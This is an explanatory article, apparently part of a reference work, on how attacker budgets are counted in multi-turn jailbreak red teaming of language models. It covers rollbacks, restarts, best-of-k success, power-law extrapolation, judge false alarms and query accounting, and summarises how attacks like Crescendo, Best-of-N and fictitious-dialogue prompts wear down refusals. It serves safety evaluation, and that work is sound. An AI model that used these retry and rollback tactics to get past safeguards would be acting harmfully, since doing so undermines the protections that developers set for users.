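# How attacker budgets are counted in multi-turn red teaming of language models

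## What a multi-turn attack is and what a budget limits

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Much red teaming of language models is jailbreaking, in which the tester tries to get a model to fulfil a request that its developers want it to refuse. A single-turn attack puts everything into one message, while a multi-turn attack works towards the request over several messages, often starting with harmless ones. Every test has an attacker budget, which limits what the attacker may use before the attack counts as a failure. Testers set this limit in messages, conversations, retries, computation, money or hours, and the same attack on the same model can succeed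 under one limit and fail under another.

### The parts of a test

A goal is one harmful request that the attacker wants fulfilled. Most tests use a list of 100 to 200 goals; HarmBench, a widely used public collection, has 200 standard text goals. The target is the model or deployed system under attack, and a deployed system may include filters around the model. The judge decides whether a reply counts as a success. The judge can be a person, but in automated tests it is usually another language model with written scoring rules.

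The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals for which the judge accepts at least one counted reply within the budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the name misleading in *Comparison requires valid measurement* because the figure counts goals reached rather than attacks that worked. If a tester sends 50 messages for each of 100 goals and gets exactly one harmful answer per goal, the ASR is 100%, although 98% of the messages failed.

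The judge also introduces error. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second. Counting the budget carefully does not correct this, and a larger budget can make it worse because each additional reply is another chance for a false alarm.

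### How a conversation differs from a single message

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write the process out formally. At turn t the attacker sends a message qₜ and the target M returns the reply

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁),

where Hₜ₋₁ is the history, the list of all earlier messages and replies. The new pair then joins the history, and the next reply depends on it too. A message that the target would refuse if it came first may therefore get an answer in fifth place, after four exchanges that make it look like a natural continuation.

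The attacker's messages can depend on the history as well. In some attacks, the attacker writes each message only after reading the last reply. In others, the attacker plans the whole sequence in advance and departs from it when the target refuses.

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker sends several messages in one conversation, so earlier messages can influence the target's later replies. In PAIR, a well-known single-turn method, an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each failure, but each version starts a new conversation with the target. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) compares PAIR, limited to five calls, with multi-turn attacks limited to five turns, which allows roughly the same amount of contact with the target. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) studies the separate question of how much conversation history an attack needs by holding the attacker's messages fixed and removing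 the earlier ones.

### The units

In a single-turn attack, each message is one call to the model, one turn, one conversation and one attempt, so it hardly matters which the tester counts. In a multi-turn attack, these counts differ because one conversation contains several turns.

A target call is one message that the attacker sends and the target answers, even if the attacker later discards it. Many papers call it a query, and Zhang and colleagues call it an interaction. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts every generated reply as a separate call, even when the provider's interface returns several in one batch. A turn is one message and its reply in the transcript that remains after any discards. *PsychoPass* (2026) likewise defines a turn as one user message followed by one assistant message. A conversation is one continuous history that the target can see. An attempt is one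 complete run at a goal, which in multi-turn work usually means a whole conversation, although some attacks automatically start several conversations within what their papers report as one run.

A rollback deletes the latest exchange and puts a different message in its place. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reject, Remember, Retry* that this is possible because the attacker's software, not the model, supplies the list of past messages at each call. If the attacker leaves a refusal off the list, the target has no record of it. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described an early automated version in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* and compared the step to editing a question in ChatGPT. Their program erased the refused question from the target's history but kept it in its own history, marked as refused, so that the attacker could learn from the failure.

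In a restart, the attacker abandons the whole conversation and begins a new one for the same goal. A cap is the limit at which the test stops a run that has not yet succeeded.

### One attack, counted several ways

An invented log shows how much the count can differ between units. The attacker has one goal. In conversation A, the target refuses the fifth message. The attacker rolls back and rewrites that message twice, but the target refuses both new versions. The attacker then restarts with conversation B, where the target refuses the third message but answers a rewritten version. The target then gives the harmful answer to the fourth message.

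| Target calls | Conversation | Message | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A | first to fourth | answers |
| 5 | A | fifth | refusal |
| 6 | A | fifth, first rewrite | refusal |
| 7 | A | fifth, second rewrite | refusal |
| 8–9 | B | first and second | answers |
| 10 | B | third | refusal |
| 11 | B | third, rewritten | answer |
| 12 | B | fourth | success |

The totals are 1 goal, 2 conversations, 1 restart, 12 target calls, 3 rollbacks and 4 refusals. The winning transcript has 4 turns and no refusal in it. Someone who read only that transcript would take this for a quick and smooth attack, and would miss two thirds of the calls. (The cost in tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, is different again, since each call resends the history.)

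Whether the attack "worked" depends on the cap.

| Cap for the goal | Where the run ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 target calls | call 10, a refusal | failure |
| 1 conversation | call 7, the end of A | failure |
| 2 rollbacks in total | call 10, with no rollback left | failure |
| 2 conversations of up to 5 turns | call 12 | success |

The wording of a budget matters as much as its number. *PsychoPass* sets a cap of two rollbacks "per attack". If an attack is one conversation, the log stays within the cap, because A uses two rollbacks and B uses one. If an attack is everything done for one goal, the log exceeds the cap with three. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, defines success as reaching the judge's threshold within a turn budget. If that budget is five turns, conversation B succeeds in four, and the other eight calls, seven in A and the refused one in B, are not counted.

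Two caps can also allow the same total number of calls and still give opposite results. A cap of two conversations with five calls each allows 10 calls in all. Under this cap, the test would stop A at its first refusal, and B would begin two calls sooner. If B then went as before, the harmful answer would arrive on call 10. Under a plain cap of 10 calls, the attacker fails because it uses two of them to rewrite a message in A that never succeeds.

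### Effort and the work factor

These caps are meant to capture what computer security has long called the work factor. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as the effort or time that an intruder would probably need to penetrate a system "when using specified amounts of expertise and resources". Expertise and resources must be specified because they affect how long an attack takes. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. A thief who types one guess every five seconds needs almost 14 hours to try them all, while a program that can test a million a second needs a hundredth of a second. Both have an eventual success rate of 100% against the same lock.

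*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that receive a request for a defamatory article. One complies on the first try, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. A test that allows ten tries gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, which hides the tenfold difference in effort. A limit of nine tries would give rates of 100% and 0%, which exaggerates the difference. A single success rate records only whether the attack reached each goal within the limit, so it gives no information about effort unless the limit is also reported.

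Chouldechova and colleagues reach the same conclusion through a statistical argument. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that is defined only relative to a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, the population of goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. Tests that give the attacker different resources therefore estimate different quantities. They liken comparing the results to comparing the three-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the two-year rate under another.

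The analogy with classical security is limited because nobody can list all the conversations that might break a language model, whereas anyone can count a PIN's combinations and calculate the worst case. Testers run particular attacks and observe when they succeed. A measured work factor is therefore the effort those attacks needed, and a better attacker may need less. If the attack in the log takes 12 calls, then 12 calls are enough for that goal, but a different attack might achieve it in fewer.

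### A budget as a list of limits

Multi-turn tests rarely have just one cap. Zhang and colleagues define the budget as maximum numbers of turns, retries, target calls and sampled strategies, where a strategy is a plan for one conversation. They added the limit on calls because an attack can retry the same turn repeatedly without adding to its turn count. *TRACE* (2026), which evaluates defences against multi-turn attacks, caps attempts and turns separately. X-Teaming gets three attempts of up to seven turns, or at most 21 turns in total, while Crescendo, the method of Russinovich and colleagues, gets three attempts of up to ten turns, or at most 30. For a third attack, Chain of Attack, *TRACE* does not measure effort in turns, because that attack can step back or stay on the same turn from one round to the next.

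Let uⱼ be the amount of unit j that the attacker had used when the judge first accepted a reply, and let bⱼ be the limit on that unit. When the limits are on totals, the goal counts as reached only if uⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every unit on the list. The log has 12 calls, 3 rollbacks and 2 conversations, so the attack fails under a budget of 50 calls, 10 rollbacks and 1 conversation. It exceeds the conversation limit, as it would if that were the only limit.

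The limit that a run reaches first is the binding one, and the other limits have no effect on that run. In the example just given, the run ends after 7 calls with 43 unused, so a paper that described it as a 50-call test would report the setting correctly but greatly overstate how much the attacker could try. The binding limit may also differ between goals within one test, because a target that refuses early uses up the retries, while one that keeps replying without providing what the attacker wants uses up the turns. Budgets with the same headline number can therefore allow very different amounts of attack. When Zhang and colleagues tightened several limits at once, some attacks became much less successful and others were almost unaffected.

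Lowering the limit on total calls only ends the run sooner, so a tester with a complete log can work out the result for any smaller total without repeating the test. If the tester lowers the limit per conversation, they have to run the attack again, because the new limit changes what the attacker does, as the cap of five calls per conversation did above.

### Robustness as a curve

Since any one cap is arbitrary, the natural remedy is to report many. He and colleagues do this for target calls. Let sᵢ(B) be 1 if the judge accepts any of the first B replies for goal i, and 0 otherwise. For n goals the success rate at budget B is

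ASR(B) = (s₁(B) + s₂(B) + … + sₙ(B)) / n,

and plotting it for every B from one call upwards gives a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall. A robust target keeps the curve low for a long way.

Such curves can cross. He and colleagues compared two repeated single-turn attacks on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the 200 HarmBench goals. In TAP, an attacker model searches through branching rewrites of a prompt, while Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies. After 5 calls, TAP had reached 60.5% of the goals and Best-of-N 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's early lead of 34 goals is a firmer finding than Best-of-N's later lead of nine, but a table of only the 100-call results would omit the early lead.

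The curve shows the smallest budget at which an attack achieves half its goals, which is close to a work factor. Ehghaghi and colleagues report this budget in computation instead of calls.

The choice of axis matters even for a single goal. The curve for the invented log steps from 0 to 1 at the twelfth call if the axis counts target calls, and at the second conversation if it counts conversations. Each curve also assumes that the other limits are fixed. If the tester had forbidden restarts, the curve in target calls would have stayed at zero no matter how many calls the attacker could make.

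## Counting attempts: how success grows with the number of tries

The simplest attacker budget is a number of attempts, and in a multi-turn attack each attempt is usually a whole conversation. With a budget of k attempts, testers normally use best-of-k success, which counts a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds. The success rate then rises with k even if the attack never improves. How fast it rises depends on how much the goals vary in difficulty, and a test with one attempt per goal cannot measure that variation.

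### The formula for one goal

Suppose that every attempt at a goal succeeds with the same probability p, and that the result of one attempt has no influence on the next. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.1, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% after five attempts, almost five times the chance after one. Each further attempt adds less, because it matters only if all earlier ones failed. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392.

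These assumptions suit an attacker who runs the same attack from scratch each time, with fresh random choices by the attacker's software or the target. In a multi-turn attack, p is the chance that a whole conversation succeeds, because the messages inside it are not independent attempts. The formula fails for attacks that learn from earlier attempts. It also fails when the target's settings make it answer the same prompt identically every time, because repeating a failed attempt then achieves nothing.

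### Why averages mislead

With n goals, each with its own probability pᵢ, the expected success rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all the goals. Averaging the probabilities first and putting the result into the formula can give the wrong answer. Three invented targets, each with an average p of 0.1, illustrate the error.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
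|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every goal | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 on half the goals, 0 on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 on a tenth of the goals, 0 on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per goal would give all three targets the same score. With enough attempts, though, an attacker succeeds on every goal against the target in the top row but on only a tenth of them against the one in the bottom row. The top row also shows the highest best-of-k success possible for that average. With repeated attempts, each increase in p adds less to best-of-k success than the one before, so varying p between goals while keeping the same average always lowers the result. Putting the average into the formula therefore overestimates success whenever goals differ in p.

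Such differences can change which attack looks better. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with 159 HarmBench goals. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaking suffixes, did better with one attempt per goal. The other attack, which randomly changes the letters of the request, overtook it within 15 attempts per goal. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. This pattern would be expected if ADV-LLM has a good chance of success on some goals and almost none on others.

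Some curves flatten well short of 100%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar attack with up to 7,200 randomly altered copies of each request. On plain Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 91.4% after 1,200 copies and 98.0% after 3,600, and stayed there. On a version with one added defence, it rose from 40.7% to 58.0%, with no gain over the last 1,200 copies. On another version, it rose only from 17.3% to 22.0%. A single average p cannot explain these plateaus, because it would make every curve approach 100%.

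A plateau does not prove that the remaining goals are out of reach. If k independent attempts at a goal all fail, the chance of success per attempt, p, could still be as high as about 3/k at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 0.04% for 7,200 attempts. If p were 0.01%, all 7,200 attempts would fail about half the time. The plateau is also specific to one attack, and a different attack may have a much better chance on the same goals.

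### Comparing 392 tries with one

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a defined probability, and the definition includes a rule for combining the attempts at each goal into one result. A test with one attempt estimates the average of pᵢ, while a best-of-k test estimates the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. These are different quantities, so a gap between the two rates is not evidence that either attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is sound if the two quantities are worth comparing and the measured rates are valid estimates of them.

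Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target chooses its words. Huang and colleagues drew eight replies from each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 replies per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising reply for the judge. They compared this with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They ran GCG for 500 steps and then generated a single reply with the final string. On Llama 2 13B, the success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

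If each reply has a 1% chance of achieving a goal, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%. The 89% could come from an attack that almost always fails on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 replies, using 392 of the 500 strings it produces during its search. GCG might still lose that comparison, but the published figures don't show whether it would.

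They then tested whether the choice of settings mattered. Using 100 harmful requests and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, they drew 49 replies per request under each of the 49 combinations. Single-try success stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Best-of-49 success, however, rose with temperature. At higher temperatures the chance of success fell for many requests, but more requests moved from practically zero to slightly above it.

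In an invented example with 100 goals, each try at a low temperature always succeeds on 20 goals and never on the other 80. At a high temperature, each try has an 80% chance of success on the 20 easy goals and a 5% chance on the 80 hard ones. With one try per goal, the attacker reaches an average of 20 goals at either temperature. With 49 tries per goal, the attacker still reaches 20 at the low temperature but about 94 at the high one. Huang and colleagues had presented certain settings as making the model more vulnerable. For a single try this was mostly untrue, and the gain came from combining more random replies with a rule that needs only one success.

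### Repeating the request without an attack

If many tries can produce such gains, an attack that uses many tries should at least beat plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by revisiting a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per goal but the unmodified requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and succeeded on 83% of the goals. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had succeeded on 88%, and most of the others on less than 60%.

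Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, so they do not compare the 83% directly with the 88%, although they expected the two judges to agree on most replies. Many of the requests are also not really harmful. One asks, "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers found that fulfilling one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, fulfilling two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. Even a single try succeeded on 31% of the requests in the original study. The result is good evidence that such comparisons should include repetition as a baseline, but weaker evidence that repetition gets harmful content out of the model.

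Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the exercise with 50 requests that were more plainly harmful and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one reply per request, none of their three judges found any successes for Llama 2 7B. With 100 replies per request, a Qwen3 model following published scoring instructions counted 50% of the goals as reached, while a person who read the replies informally put the figure at about 42%. Repetition exposes failures that a single try misses, though on this evidence fewer than the 83% suggests.

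They also showed that the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a ranking. Against another small model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewrites the request through five parallel searches, with up to 25 replies, succeeded on 64% of goals. DeepInception, which uses a fictional framing and got one reply, succeeded on 32%. When both attacks were limited to five replies, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. DeepInception's rise fits the earlier point about averages. If every goal had p = 0.32, five tries should have succeeded on 85% of them, not 66%. With 50 goals and a single run, chance could account for part of that shortfall.

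Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. But any target with small, uneven chances of failure will still look much weaker after hundreds of tries than after one.

### An attempt curve for newer models

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) gives curves for somewhat newer open models. Its attack writes a fictitious dialogue, including the target's supposed earlier answers, and sends it all at once, so each attempt looks like a multi-turn conversation but uses only one target call. The attack had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench goals. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete harmful instructions and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

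| Target | Score 4 or 5: 10 attempts | 50 | 100 | Score 5: 10 attempts | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120B | 40 | 74 | 90 | 28 | 46 | 72 |
| gpt-oss:20B | 76 | 96 | 100 | 48 | 78 | 90 |
| llama3.1:70B | 96 | 100 | 100 | 36 | 68 | 90 |
| qwen3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 88 | 94 |

(The paper writes "ASR@4" for the share of goals with a score of at least 4. In Feng and colleagues' paper, the number after the @ is the number of attempts.)

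The budget greatly affects how robust the strongest target appears. At the lower threshold, gpt-oss:120B is 36 percentage points ahead of the smaller model in its family after 10 attempts, but only 10 points ahead after 100. At the stricter threshold, the gap is about 20 points at both budgets. A report that gave only the lower threshold at 100 attempts would show three of the four targets as completely broken, although their results at 10 attempts are quite different.

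Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that returns diminish and that attempts beyond about 50 bring limited benefit. That fits the three weaker targets at the lower threshold, where the attack had succeeded on at least 96% of the goals by attempt 50. At the higher threshold, however, the second fifty attempts added 12 points for gpt-oss:20B and 22 for llama3.1:70B. For gpt-oss:120B they added 16 points at the lower threshold and 26 at the higher one, which is more than the attack gained between 10 and 50 attempts. A tester who stopped at 50 would have missed more than a third of the goals on which this model eventually gave a fully harmful answer.

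The attack learns from its earlier attempts, so the simple formula does not strictly apply, but it is still a useful comparison. If all 50 goals were equally hard and the attempts independent, 40% success after 10 attempts would imply 92% after 50 and over 99% after 100. The measured figures are 74% and 90%. Learning should, if anything, raise the success rate, so the shortfall suggests that the goals differ greatly in difficulty. Each goal accounts for two percentage points, so differences of a few points mean little.

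### Predicting success at larger budgets

Thousands of attempts at every goal are expensive, so testers would like to predict the curve from a small sample. Hughes, Price and colleagues proposed a simple rule for this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), the paper that introduced the attack with randomly altered copies. They found that success approximately followed a power law,

−log ASR(k) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ,

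where a and b are constants fitted to each combination of attack, target and judge. When success is close to 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of goals not yet reached. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve that share.

This looks inconsistent with the formula for one goal, where the chance of remaining unreached falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a study of repeated sampling on benchmark problems, explains the difference with a proof. The average over many problems follows a power law exactly when the share of very hard ones has a particular shape, with the density of p near zero proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. For large k and small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ, so the share of goals still unreached is about

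∫ e⁻ᵏᵖ · c · pᵇ⁻¹ dp ≈ C · k⁻ᵇ,

where c and C are constants. After k attempts the goals that remain are mostly those with p below about 1/k. The late part of the curve therefore depends on how many very hard goals the list contains, and b can change if the tester changes the list.

Feng and colleagues built a prediction method on this idea. They assumed that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take the required shape near zero. They used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate after 1,000, for 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Their predictions differed from the measured rates by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points when they put each goal's observed success rate into the one-goal formula.

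Predicting success from each goal's observed rate fails because it treats a goal with no successes so far as impossible. If a goal's true success rate is p = 0.002 per attempt, there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts all fail. The method would then estimate p as zero and predict no success at any budget, although the real chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%. The method therefore tends to underestimate success, whereas using one average rate for all goals overestimates it.

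A tester who has made n attempts at a goal can estimate the chance of success within k attempts without fitting a statistical model, as long as k is no larger than n. If c of the n attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them contains at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in 100 attempts, the estimate for k = 10 is 10%.

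Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested the power law over a longer range, with 10,000 tries at each of 400 harmful requests on two small Qwen2.5 models. The exponent b rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off, instead of staying constant. Biroli proposes a different distribution of difficulty, with fewer extremely hard requests than a power law would require. When fitted to 100 variants of each request, this distribution typically predicted the share of requests that would still have no successful try at much larger budgets to within a factor of 1.2. Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution was typically off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two models.

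Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential rise. Biroli attributes this to short lists of requests. Once an attack has almost certainly succeeded on all but the hardest request, the rest of the curve follows the one-goal formula for that request alone. In random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential rise began later when the subset was larger, as expected if short lists are the cause.

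The disagreement is fairly narrow in practice. On the smaller Qwen model, Biroli's method and the Beta distribution were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. By then, fewer than one request in a thousand had not yet succeeded, according to the main judge, so the difference would hardly affect the success rate. It matters more on robust targets, where many goals remain unmet at the end of the test. Most of Biroli's runs also added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outside attacker cannot do, although a check with altered text gave the same general pattern. For now, the evidence reasonably supports extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000, but a single fixed exponent is a poor basis for extrapolating much further.

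Biroli's results also show that the same number of tries can describe different attacks. An attacker can use 100 tries on 100 variants of a request, or on 10 variants with 10 replies each. In the fitted model, extra replies and new variants are interchangeable only for the first few replies per variant, roughly 2 to 15 on the safety-trained models. After that, more replies to the same variant add less than new variants would, because a variant that has failed many times is probably unlikely to succeed.

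### How judge errors accumulate

The best-of-k formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a target never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 replies per goal and independent errors, the judge would report a false success on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ of the goals, or about 39%. With 392 replies, the figure would be 98%, the same as for a target that does give a harmful reply 1% of the time. A high best-of-k rate alone therefore cannot show whether the target gives rare harmful replies or the judge makes rare mistakes.

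Real judges differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. Biroli had two automated judges score the same replies, then checked a sample by hand without seeing their verdicts. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of replies, and only 14% of those were harmful. The HarmBench judge flagged 0.3%, and 79% of those were harmful. On these figures, about 3.8% of all replies were false alarms by Granite Guardian and 0.06% were false alarms by the HarmBench judge. If errors were independent, over 50 tries Granite Guardian would produce false successes on about 86% of goals and the HarmBench judge on about 3%.

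These figures are worst cases because they assume that the judge's errors are independent. Judges tend to misclassify particular kinds of request or reply, so false successes cluster on certain goals. For a given average error rate, this clustering lowers the share of goals with at least one false success, just as uneven chances of success lower the best-of-k rate. However, clustered errors are harder to detect because repeating the attempt reproduces them.

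*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels and finds that attacks with many samples accumulate false alarms in practice. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction, which multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that humans also considered harmful). The labels cover only replies that one automated judge had already flagged, which are unusually difficult cases. The paper's description of judges as little better than a coin flip therefore doesn't apply to the plain refusals that make up most of a test.

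Multiplying by precision is also too harsh when a goal has several flagged replies, because only one of them needs to be genuine. If half of all flagged replies are genuine and the errors are independent, a goal with one flagged reply has a 50% chance of being a real success, and a goal with three has an 88% chance. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrects its results using this second approach, which accounts for the number of flagged replies. The correction lowered success rates considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling remained much more effective than a single try. False alarms often affected it less than the single-try baseline, because most successful runs contained several harmful replies.

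Whether a best-of-k result holds up after judge errors are corrected therefore depends partly on when the tester stops. Stopping at the first flagged reply saves attempts, but each success then rests on one verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead. This helps less when the judge repeats the same mistake. A panel of judges may not help either, because on some goals the paper's judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a person has to read the replies for those goals.

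## Counting calls to the target model instead of conversations

Two attacks given the same number of attempts can make different numbers of calls to the target model. A single-turn attempt may take one call, while a multi-turn attempt may take six or more. Counting target calls corrects for this and can change which attack looks stronger. It works only if everyone counts the same calls, and published papers often count different ones.

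### An invented pair of attacks

Suppose a single-message attack succeeds 8% of the time and a six-call conversation succeeds 35% of the time. Assume also that all goals are equally hard, tries are independent, and each conversation uses all six calls.

| Budget for each attack | Single messages | Six-call conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 8% | 35% |
| 6 calls | 39% | 35% |
| 12 calls | 63% | 58% |

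With one attempt each, the conversation looks more than four times as effective as the single message. With six calls each, single messages are slightly ahead, succeeding with probability 1 − 0.92⁶, or 39%, compared with 35% for one conversation. With twelve calls, the attacker can hold two conversations and succeed with probability 1 − 0.65², or 58%, which is still a little less than the 63% for twelve single messages.

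The two attacks would tie if six single messages also had a 35% chance of success. More generally, a conversation of m calls that succeeds with probability c is worth the same as m independent messages that each succeed with probability

r = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/m).

Here r is 6.9%. The conversation makes better use of six calls only if a single message succeeds less often than that.

Caps that are not multiples of six favour single messages even more. With five calls, the attacker cannot finish a conversation and so gets nothing from it, while five single messages succeed 34% of the time. With eleven calls, one conversation succeeds 35% of the time and eleven single messages succeed 60% of the time.

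All of this assumes that tries are independent and that goals are equally hard. Suppose instead that half the goals are out of reach for both attacks, and that on the other half a message succeeds 16% of the time and a conversation 70%. The one-attempt averages are still 8% and 35%, but conversations now do better than repeated messages, by 35% to 32% at six calls and by 45.5% to 43.8% at twelve. Uneven difficulty lowers the success rate of repeated messages more because they rely on more tries.

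The calls may also not be independent, so a tester cannot treat what the formula gives for a one-call success rate as a measurement. *Not All Turns Matter*, for example, sets the target's temperature to 0, which should make it give nearly the same reply whenever it receives the same message. The attacker then has to reword the message each time, and the tester has to run the extra calls to find out how much the rewording helps.

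### How much of a published gap could be extra calls

*AutoAdv* (2025) presents an automated attack that revises its messages based on the target's replies. It succeeded on 86% of goals with five turns and 35% with one. The paper attributes the improvement to adapting to replies and gradually steering the conversation. But if five independent single messages each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Real goals differ in difficulty, so five separate messages would probably fall short of 88%, and the conversation may well have helped, but the two published rates aren't enough to tell.

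The same problem affects *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks. It compares conversations with single prompts that ADV-LLM wrote for the same harmful requests, with one attempt each. The gap grows with the number of turns, but longer conversations also give the multi-turn attacker more calls, while the single-turn attacker still gets one. *MultiBreak* also groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, so the longer groups may contain harder requests.

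In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against another AI agent, the extra calls made little difference. On the hardest tasks, peak success during training was 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with a single message, which takes as little as a third of the calls. The single-message attacker was allowed more tokens to compensate, but it hardly used the extra ones and settled on prompts of about 70 tokens. If a second message had succeeded independently at the same rate, at least one of the two would have succeeded 93% of the time.

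Extra calls are an implausible explanation for some multi-turn gains. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether AI agents can be persuaded to make unauthorized payments. Attacks with forged receipts caused 1 such payment in 2,184 single-turn trials and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn trials. At the single-turn rate, an attacker would need about 115 independent messages to match one conversation's chance of success, although this estimate is very rough because it is based on one success. Other techniques gained much less from multiple turns: false claims of authority went from 5 successes in 18,885 trials to 13 in 17,666, and plain requests for a transfer went from 1 success to 3. The paper warns that a few similar attacks can produce an overall multi-turn advantage, and recommends reporting results by technique.

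### What papers include in a query

An automated attack may call an attacker model and a judge as well as the target. All of these calls use the attacker's resources, but only calls to the target reach the company that runs the target. Many papers report a single number of "queries", which may include calls to one, two or all three.

He and colleagues report attacker-model calls separately from target calls, leaving out calls to the judge and any prompt filters. In one of their setups, an attack called ReNeLLM reached 60% of the goals with a budget of one target call per goal, but it needed an average of 17.46 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls per goal, though many goals took fewer, and an average of 7.14 attacker calls. ReNeLLM needs far fewer target calls, but PAIR could cost less for someone who pays for both models. In another setup, against Llama-3.1-70B, ReNeLLM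 needed 4 target calls and 30.34 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 and 19.97.

*Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines a query budget as all calls to the target, plus any to an attacker model, per successful jailbreak. The paper's attack, lexical insertion prompting (SLIP), has no separate attacker model because the target writes the material the attack builds on. The table gives the paper's averages over eleven targets for AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests.

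| Attack | Queries per success | Success rate | Models included in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP | 7.9 | 94.7% | target, possibly format repair |
| Crescendo | 8.8 | 79.6% | target and attacker |
| X-Teaming | 9.5 | 91.7% | target and attacker |
| ActorBreaker | 11.7 | 81.8% | target and attacker |
| TAP | 26.4 | 65.0% | target and attacker |
| PAIR | 35.3 | 47.0% | target and attacker |

SLIP has the lowest total but may not make the fewest target calls. If Crescendo makes one attacker call for each target call, about 4.4 of its 8.8 queries go to the target. X-Teaming's 9.5 would likewise include fewer than five. SLIP could then make more target calls than either, though still far fewer than PAIR. These totals are averages, and the counts vary widely between targets. On Claude Opus 4.5, SLIP needed 22.6 queries and Crescendo 10.2, while on Gemini 2.5 Pro SLIP needed 3.8 and Crescendo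 10.9.

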